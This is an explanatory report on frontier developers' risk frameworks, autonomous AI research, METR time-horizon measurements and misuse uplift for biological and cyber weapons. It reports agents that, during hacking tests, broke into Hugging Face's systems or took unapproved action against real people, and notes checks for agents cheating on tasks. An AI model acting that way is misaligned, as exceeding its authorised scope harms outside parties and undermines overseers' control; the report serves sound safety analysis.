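# Catastrophic risk from AI systems that do research and act on their own, and how developers' risk frameworks treat it

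## Risk frameworks and the claim they make about research and agents

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a frontier model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models whose general abilities come close to or exceed those of Google's other models, so its threshold moves with each release. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, uses a fixed threshold and covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

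All three companies publish a risk framework, a document that sets out in advance which model abilities the developer would treat as dangerous, how it will look for them, and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks deal only with the worst outcomes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, leaves more ordinary concerns to the company's usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. Developers began writing these documents voluntarily, but laws in California and the European Union now cover some of the same subjects.

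The reasoning has an if-then form. In Google's version, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each. That set becomes the capability threshold. They then test models against it, giving each model the tools and computing power that a determined outsider might add. They also set an alert threshold slightly below the capability threshold, to catch models that might otherwise cross it between rounds of testing.

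If a model crosses a threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could remove the developer's built-in protections. Others apply while the model is in use, such as monitoring or blocking users who try to get around its refusals. Staff estimate the remaining risk, and an internal governance body decides whether to go ahead. For its main thresholds, Google also requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

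For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases a model that can meaningfully help novices (people with only a basic technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat.

This is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, because a developer can decide now what would show that a future model is dangerous without having to predict whether it will be. But the "if" is only as reliable as the tests, which leave a lot to judgement. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. The "then" depends on the company keeping to its own document. Developers know about both problems. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI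 Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the elements that recur across the industry include testing that does not underestimate a model, conditions for halting development, and oversight from inside and outside the company.

### The three main frameworks

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance. OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind the next spring.

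| Framework | First version | Versions in between | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 and 2.2 (spring 2025), 3.0 to 3.3 (February to May 2026) | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | none | 2, dated 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 |

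Anthropic revises its framework most often, with five versions in 2026. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) called "a comprehensive rewrite", separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three and probably the closest to being replaced. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was under way. No successor appears to have come out since. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how its practices fit the new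 laws, but OpenAI (2026) wrote on publishing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". OpenAI therefore still judges its models by a document that contains a forecast from April 2025.

### The claim of April 2025

OpenAI said it was revising its framework partly because its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. Until then, the company wrote, its models' own limitations had made them safe to release in the areas it was tracking, even without safeguards. But it was now "on the cusp of systems that can do new science", and these systems were also "increasingly agentic", which means able to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one.

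OpenAI's claim concerns risk, so it could be true even if no disaster followed. OpenAI wrote "soon" without giving a date, and it named two properties, scientific ability and agency, without saying which one creates the danger or whether both are needed. A model that can do new science but only answers questions still needs a person to act on the answers, while an agent with no scientific talent might do plenty of damage to computer networks. OpenAI did not argue for the forecast in that passage, but used it to explain why the company had to start designing safeguards it could rely on.

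To assess the claim, one has to break it into questions that evidence could bear on:

- Is severe harm plausible, in the sense that someone can trace a believable chain of events from a model's abilities to harm on that scale?
- By what route would the harm come about: people misusing the model, an accident, or AI speeding up AI research itself?
- How capable does a model have to be before the risk is meaningful?
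- Does the mix of research ability and agency call for a risk tier of its own, or do the tiers for weapons and cyberattacks already cover it?

### How much harm is severe

All of these questions depend on the meaning of "severe", which developers and the law define very differently. OpenAI defines it as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It set this high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

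Anthropic gives no general figure for what counts as "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It is more specific in its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, which refers to an event with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Google distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm but gives no figure for either.

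SB 53 sets the lowest bar for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Anthropic expressly declines to adopt statutory definitions such as this one in its policy, and meets the law's requirements through separate documents.

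Suppose an unsupervised AI agent steals $3 billion from a bank's customers and physically hurts no one. California would count this as a catastrophe because it is a single unsupervised theft of more than $1 billion. To meet OpenAI's threshold, the loss would have to be more than sixty times as large. The theft would also be unlikely to destabilise global systems in Anthropic's sense.

SB 53 differs from OpenAI's definition in more than its smaller numbers, because it applies its damage threshold to each incident. If an agent stole $750 million on each of 400 occasions, the $300 billion total would reach OpenAI's figure, but the thefts would not reach SB 53's unless a court treated them as one incident.

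Numerical thresholds let outsiders check whether an event qualifies. But the harm that worries many researchers most, people losing control of AI systems, could begin without any deaths or financial losses. Anthropic's wording covers such a case more naturally than a casualty count does, but two reasonable people could apply it to the same event and disagree.

### Routes to harm

Misuse is the simplest route. A person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, either through the developer's product or with a stolen copy of the model. The standard example is a terrorist group that gets help with a weapon from a chatbot.

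An accident is harm that no person intended. The cause may be mundane, such as a badly worded instruction that an agent follows literally. It may also be misalignment, in which a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend.

A case from 2026 shows the difference. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. OpenAI had asked them to hack only within the test, and nobody there meant them to attack an outside company, so the breach was an accident. It was also a case of misalignment because of the means the agents chose.

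Developers sort these risks by the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about a model with strong cybersecurity skills, separates misuse by malicious people from unauthorised actions by the model itself. Filtering users' requests helps against misuse but does little about unauthorised actions, which can happen inside the company before anyone outside has access. Mistakes by a well-meaning model don't clearly fit either category, though some of the same safeguards, such as monitoring what an agent does and limiting what it can access, would catch some of them.

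Faster AI research could cause harm indirectly, by bringing every other dangerous ability sooner and leaving people less time to prepare. Google describes it as a "cross-cutting risk factor".

### High and Critical capability

For the level at which risk becomes meaningful, OpenAI uses two thresholds, and both words have a technical sense. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, the company described High capability as ability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release. At Critical it needs them during development as well, whatever the plans for release. (Google's "Critical Capability Levels" are a different thing: that is simply Google's name for its main thresholds.)

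Cybersecurity shows how the two levels differ. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, which would lead to more attacks of the kinds that already happen. One way a model can reach Critical is by being able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human involved.

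The line is less clear than the definitions suggest. Skilled people already find and exploit such flaws. It would be new for someone to do this without their help, and once an old kind of attack becomes easy enough, it can look like a new kind. OpenAI uses its own judgement to decide where that point lies.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, after the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then judged the new safeguards sufficient.

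Less than seventeen months had passed since the forecast, so by the company's own assessment "soon" was a fair description, at least for cybersecurity. Astra's rating is weaker evidence for the forecast's claim about new science, because finding software flaws is a narrow kind of research and the rating describes what the model could do with the right tools and access. It doesn't measure how likely harm is once safeguards are in place.

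OpenAI's tiers do not follow the wording of its forecast very closely. A capability gets thresholds of its own, as what OpenAI calls a Tracked Category, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale OpenAI has set.
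- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly stop or repair it.

Three areas met OpenAI's criteria for High and Critical thresholds: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is research ability applied to AI itself. The ability to act for long stretches without human direction did not, and OpenAI listed it as Long-range Autonomy among areas for further study, which have no such thresholds. OpenAI has no category for new science in general, although Anthropic's research threshold extends in principle to fields such as energy and robotics. OpenAI's tiers therefore cover only part of the two properties it singled out in April 2025. They include scientific ability where it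 concerns weapons, computer security or AI, and they treat agency mainly as something that makes those abilities more dangerous.

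## What counts as autonomous research and as acting like an agent

Scientific ability and agency, the two properties in OpenAI's forecast, are hard to define because they come in degrees. A model that explains a graph to a chemist and a model that runs the chemist's whole project both help with science, but only the second makes most of the chemist's decisions.

### Degrees of autonomy in research

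One way to grade research autonomy is by how much of the work a person hands over to the AI. Suppose the chemist wants to know why a battery loses capacity as it ages.

- Answering a question: the chemist asks what could cause a sudden dip in a graph, and the model suggests some explanations. The chemist does everything else.
- Carrying out a set task: the chemist asks for the same analysis without the readings from a faulty sensor. The model writes and runs the code, but the chemist has already decided what to do and can tell whether the answer looks right.
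- Running a project: the chemist asks for an additive that halves the loss. The model picks an approach, designs the experiments, drops the ideas that fail and reports what worked.
- Choosing the goal: the model decides that battery ageing is worth studying in the first place, or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

Research can reasonably be called autonomous once the AI runs the project, because it then chooses or carries out most of the steps from idea to tested result. The boundary is blurry, since a person can assign a task so broad that it amounts to a project.

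AI companies mostly describe their systems as somewhere between doing set tasks and running projects. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) describes as a system that can carry out well-defined work, and so set tasks. Anthropic said the same month that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a given task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. That sounds closer to running a project, though it depends on how much the prompt leaves open. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes the industry similarly. It reports that AI systems in some projects now propose and test their own ideas, but people still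 set the priorities and judge which results to follow up.

Autonomy is separate from difficulty. On this scale, a model that solves a famous problem at a mathematician's request has less autonomy than one that thinks up a trivial question and answers it.

### Three scales of agency

Agency combines several things, and a system can have a lot of one and very little of another.

Task length is the easiest aspect of autonomy to measure. When METR began measuring it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it observed that agents often had the knowledge needed for each step but still failed to string the steps together.

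Access is what the system can use. A chatbot with no tools can only produce text. With a sealed-off computer, it can also run code, and with an open internet connection, it can contact strangers. A payment account lets it buy things, and laboratory equipment lets it mix substances.

Approval covers how often a person has to authorize what the system does. A programmer can approve each command before a coding agent runs it, approve only the overall plan, or look at nothing until the work is finished.

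Length depends mostly on what the model can do, while access and approval depend mostly on what people allow. So a developer can remove much of a capable model's agency without retraining it. People can also allow more than they intended. AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026 describes a test in which AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, open internet access and fewer safety filters than usual. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unapproved action against real people and organisations.

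### Research ability without agency, and agency without research

On 23 November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network, which researchers had been trying to do for decades. In the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quoted their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

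This took very advanced research ability but almost no agency. The model only had to write out an idea for an algorithm, which it could do without contacting anyone, spending anything or changing anything outside the conversation. People did the rest of the work.

An AI system can also act like an agent without doing research. METR's *Notes* include a case from March 2026 in which the researcher Nikola Jurkovic had Claude Opus 4.6 rebuild two existing video games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, to run in a text-only window. A job like that takes many steps, and an agent has to keep track of how they fit together, but it discovers nothing because someone has already designed the games.

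Scientific ability and agency are harder to separate in experimental fields. An AI system that runs a chemistry project has to order materials, operate equipment or direct people who do, and keep working for weeks. Mathematics and theoretical computer science are unusual because a researcher can reach a finished result just by thinking and writing. An AI system's work in these fields is therefore good evidence of its scientific ability but reveals little about its agency.

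### Who did what in recent discoveries

Headlines about AI discoveries tend not to distinguish between choosing the problem, having the idea and checking the result. For the spanning tree algorithm, these contributions are fairly easy to separate. Computer scientists chose the problem, the model had the main ideas, and the human authors checked them. Other researchers took up the result within days. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper from the same month on a related problem, cites it and includes its own computer-checkable proofs.

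Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, released on 2 December 2026, has a longer chain of checks. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving points around a space, here a standard type of infinite-dimensional space called a Hilbert space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator must keep all the points of some smaller part of the space inside that part. The part has to contain more than the single point zero. The counterexample is an operator for which no such part exists.

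Anthropic credits the paper and its formal proof to an internal Claude research model. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The formal proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how an outside group rebuilt the proof from Anthropic's files and ran it through three independent checkers, all of which passed it. The group also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for the wider class of Banach spaces, so another one of those would have settled nothing new.

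Humans played no part in checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean and six checkers have passed it, but nobody can explain why it works. Reports also differ on who should get credit. Novaknown's headline credits Claude, while Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credits a mathematician at Anthropic who had Claude's help.

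A proof that passes a machine checker is valid, but it may not prove the intended theorem, and the result may not be new. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October, about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem that the matching paper announced, according to Novaknown. The mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems from a well-known list by Paul Erdős, and 14 turned out to be in earlier papers, though the AI may have reached those answers by itself.

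*Robin*, a 2025 paper by Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues at the non-profit research lab FutureHouse, describes a system of AI agents of the same name. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, proposed that helping certain retinal cells clear debris faster might treat it, and picked drugs to try. Human scientists ran the experiments. Robin then analysed the data and suggested the next round, which led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. The evidence came from cells in a dish, so showing that ripasudil treats the disease would take trials in patients.

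In each of these cases, people had decided what was worth finding out before the AI started. Famous mathematical problems are especially easy to give to an AI because everyone already agrees on what would count as a solution. That probably explains part of the recent run of results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, with the gains clustered in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

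### Automating science, automating AI research, and recursive self-improvement

AI research differs from other sciences in that it produces the systems doing the research. A drug for eye disease does nothing to improve Robin, but a better way to train models makes the next model better, and that model may then find a still better way to train its successor.

AISI uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of AI research and development to AI, including writing code, repairing research infrastructure and running experiments. It reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, in which the process needs no human intervention. AISI does not assume that anyone will get there, and it notes reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the automation could go, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET,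 a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of recursive self-improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good. He wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Companies use the newer term in incompatible ways. Fortune reports that some apply it to any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others mean AI doing the job fully autonomously. Under the loose definition, it has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out to Fortune that people have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. There is no public sign that it has happened anywhere under AISI's definition. Scribner (2026), in *The AI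 doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments "as directed by humans". Because humans direct the work, this is AI R&D automation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated a speed-up of very roughly a doubling, which is also AI R&D automation.

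A definition that applies only once nobody intervenes is clear but not much use as a warning, because by then it would be late to act. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) reports on 35 researchers who divide self-improving AI into five levels, which gives people earlier signs to watch for. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit that works on security policy, discusses how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

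It makes sense to ask about configurations because companies can give the same model different amounts of autonomy. Suppose two companies use the same model for AI research. At the first, staff choose each experiment and read each result. The second lets the model plan the experiments, train a successor and hand over to it. A test of the model would give both companies the same score, but only the second comes close to meeting AISI's definition.

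### How a time horizon works

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to quantify what agents can do. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) proposed grading tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then seeing how far up that scale an AI system gets.

METR's tasks, which number about 230 according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it relies on an expert's estimate of the time instead. The AI agent gets six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for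 runs in which it cheated.

For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. With *t* for the time a task takes a person, *h* for the agent's horizon and *β* for how steeply its success falls off, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which is always shorter. For an agent with *h* = 8 hours and *β* = 1, the 80% horizon is 2 hours, because 1 / (1 + 2/8) = 0.8.

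An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. An agent with this horizon can't necessarily do a day of anybody's job, because METR's tasks come with all the necessary background, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

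The trend has been steep:

| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The outcome was near the top of that range, since a working week is roughly 40 hours. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which also puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice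 a year from 2019 to 2025.

### METR's results of November 2026

In its latest results, published on 20 November, METR reports that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

One problem is that the tests had become too easy for the models. In May METR warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on its existing tasks. To find where an agent's success rate drops to one half, METR needs plenty of tasks on which the agent fails, and it was running out of them. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours came with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would help, but timing three professionals on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of paid work, which is probably why METR most often has to estimate the human time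 for long tasks. The November update added tasks far longer than those in the original collection, and its human times for them are estimates.

METR also added more open-ended work, which is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That bar is presumably lower than real usefulness. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

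The evaluation-design test involves choosing a goal on a small scale, since designing a good evaluation starts with deciding what is worth measuring. If models are worse at this than at coding, that fits the pattern in the discoveries, where people chose the problems. But the grades rose so fast that this is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

Outside checks of the statistics support the trend more than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A steady doubling time also may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are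 almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The larger dispute is about how well time horizons predict performance on ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal figures with METR-style horizons extrapolated from the models' general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a fair objection to reading METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers, but less of an objection to METR, which has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. METR researchers found in March that project maintainers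 would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automated tests on a popular benchmark.

How reassuring the gap is depends on the task. Much of a researcher's work is messy in ways that METR's tasks are not, but breaking into a computer system is closer to the problems models handle best, because the attacker can tell at once whether the attack has worked.

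## Misuse: whether research ability in AI helps people cause mass harm

Breaking into computer systems and making weapons both take skills that few people have, and most of those people don't want to hurt anyone. The worry about misuse is that AI could give these skills to many more people, including some who want to cause harm. All three main frameworks cover this risk for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI's and Google's also cover it for cyberattacks.

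The argument is a chain of five links:

1. The model has knowledge or skill that is useful for causing mass harm.
2. Someone who wants to cause mass harm gets access to it.
3. The model's help removes the barrier that was really holding that person back.
4. The remaining practical steps succeed.
5. The harm is severe.

Disaster follows only if every link in the chain holds. If each of the last four links has a one in ten chance of holding, even a fully capable model leads to disaster in only one case in 10,000. This is the main reason to doubt the argument, but the calculation can mislead because many people can try and one model can help with several links. If AI doubles the chances at three links, the overall risk rises eightfold.

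### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person or team can achieve with an AI system than without it. Measuring it requires a baseline, because a would-be attacker without the system could still use a library, a search engine or an older model. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google uses a baseline without generative AI. For its higher weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests a baseline in which the best AI models available are those of 2023.

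The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 science graduates could make a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, 10 in 1,000 could do it with a model that anyone can now download, and 11 in 1,000 could do it with a company's new model. The new model increases the number who could make the weapon elevenfold compared with the 2021 tools, but by only 10% compared with the downloadable model.

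A fixed baseline stops a developer from approving a long series of models on the grounds that each is only slightly more dangerous than the last. But once free models offer the same help, holding back a new one protects hardly anyone. To allow for this, Google's staff can consider whether another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards when they decide on a release. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company did it, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

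### The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks

The frameworks define their chemical and biological thresholds as follows:

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model can stand in for the scarce world-class expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of that kind |
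| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself, with equipment and no human intervention |
| Google | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | The model helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

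Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help to beginners. The higher one, CB-2, concerns help to a team that has, for example, millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from leading universities, and that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Because such a team is far more skilled than beginners, an experiment with beginners is a poor guide to CB-2.

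Anthropic and OpenAI mostly ask what a model would let someone do, which covers the first and third links of the chain, while Google asks how much extra harm to expect, which covers all five. Google's question is closer to what matters but harder to answer, because no experiment can measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High threshold covers automated attacks and the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. The ability to devise and carry out a new kind of attack, given only a general goal, is enough to make a model Critical. Google's only cyber threshold covers models that help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

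Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the core threats in its August 2026 Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this odd. He understood the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thought that developers have to deal with them in practice.

### Whether the models have the skill

The best models already outscore experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). But experts wrote the questions in technical language, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can help a beginner who doesn't know what to ask, or that it can solve a problem no expert has solved.

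Anthropic therefore also has people attempt research with its models and asks specialists to grade the results. It did this with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, which it judged to be below CB-2. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The exercise had two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

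If 16 hours is two working days, that is a speed-up of about seven times. However, no report so far, even from a team of experts, has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. A world-class specialist is valuable partly for this judgement, so the finding supports Anthropic's decision.

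Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted the method, and wanted to know what score would have put the model over the threshold. He also expects a model to make a sudden jump at some point, when someone finds a way around the weaknesses that limit current models. He was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". This is a serious problem for a policy that depends on early warning, because a run of modest score improvements would look the same whether or not a jump was coming.

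Since the summer, Anthropic has been less sure that its models fall below the CB-2 threshold. In June, it called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". CB-2 requires a model to substitute for scarce experts. If it required only significant help, as CB-1 does, Mythos 5 would presumably have crossed it.

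### Who gets access

Developers can prevent misuse of a dangerous capability by keeping it from people who would abuse it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company sells one underlying model in two forms: anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes.

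Filters struggle with biology because a doctor and a would-be poisoner can ask the same question about a disease. Anthropic wrote that sophisticated attackers, who may include states with weapons programmes, know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Because the two are hard to tell apart, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, which also hindered honest biologists.

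The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz says around 50,000 people used the models without these filters. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted use of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic checked the logs and considered the risk low. Contractors giving feedback on a model are unlikely to be terrorists, so the direct danger was probably small in both cases. The bigger worry, which Anthropic shares, is that there may be similar gaps that nobody has found.

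In a report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic described unnamed users who had attempted research that could have led to biological weapons, according to the broadcaster WDBO. Anthropic can count only the attempts it detects, and it doesn't control other companies' models. An attacker whom one company turns away can use an open model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

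### Whether AI gets novices past the real barrier

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how healthy cells look, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. A lack of this knowledge, rather than a lack of information, may stop most would-be attackers. If so, a beginner may still get stuck even with a chatbot that explains everything perfectly.

Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly chose 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped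 laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

AI seemed to help more with parts of the work:

- **Growing cells:** 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. This fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.
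- **Speed:** the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- **Partial progress:** a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

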